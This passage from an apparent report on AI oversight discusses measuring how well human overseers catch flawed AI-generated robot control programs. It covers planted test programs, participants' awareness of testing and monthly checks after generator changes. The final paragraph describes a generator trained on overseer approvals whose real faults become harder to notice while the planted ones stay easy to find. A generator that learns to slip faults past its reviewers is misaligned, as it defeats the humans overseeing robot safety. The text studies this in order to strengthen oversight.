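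Another option is to keep planting flawed programs in the overseers' ordinary work. Airports already do something similar, projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling screeners afterwards that the image was a test (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). In that paper's experiments, students looked for a letter among similar ones, and extra trials with a known target made them better at finding the rare real targets. However, the benefit depended on how often the extra trials contained the same kind of target. Planting only bad thresholds might not help overseers find missing constraints, so a depot should rotate through all four classes of flaw.

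The evidence for planting test cases is mixed. The breast-screening study found that it did no better than having two people check each scan. The results also apply only while the planting continues. If 1% of a depot's policies are flawed and it plants enough flawed ones to bring the total to 6%, it learns how overseers perform at 6%, not at 1%. The depot would also need a reliable way to stop a planted policy from reaching a robot if an overseer approves it.

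### Participants who know they are being tested

People in an experiment may read more carefully than usual, so researchers often hide its purpose. Participants in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* believed the study was about improving code review in general. Hiding the purpose makes less sense with overseers, because looking for misaligned logic is their job. Still, they shouldn't know how many programs are flawed, which kinds of fault to expect, or that each sound program has a flawed twin.

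Unannounced test programs in ordinary work are the best check on this too. Overseers can agree in advance that some of their programs will be tests without knowing which. If they catch 80% in the formal test and 50% at work, the depot should use the lower figure. The comparison can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of rarity, but the depot can judge how much to trust an approval without separating them.

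### When the generator changes

A result applies only to the combination of generator, language, specification and overseers tested. A new language model may write longer programs or choose more persuasive names, and a new readability filter may change which programs reach the overseer. AI reviewers are improving so quickly that a result for overseers who use them may be out of date before publication.

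Repeating the full test every few months would be expensive, but a small monthly check can show when it is needed. Suppose the depot plants ten flawed programs a month and repeats the full test if overseers miss two or more. If their hit rate has fallen from 95% to 70%, the check will trigger a new test 85% of the time. If their hit rate is still 95%, it will trigger one 9% of the time, or about once a year.

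Training the generator on overseers' approvals would make its real faults harder to notice, while the planted faults would stay as easy to find as before. The monthly score would then hold steady even as the approvals became less reliable. To guard against this, the depot would have to produce new faults from the current generator each time instead of reusing old ones.
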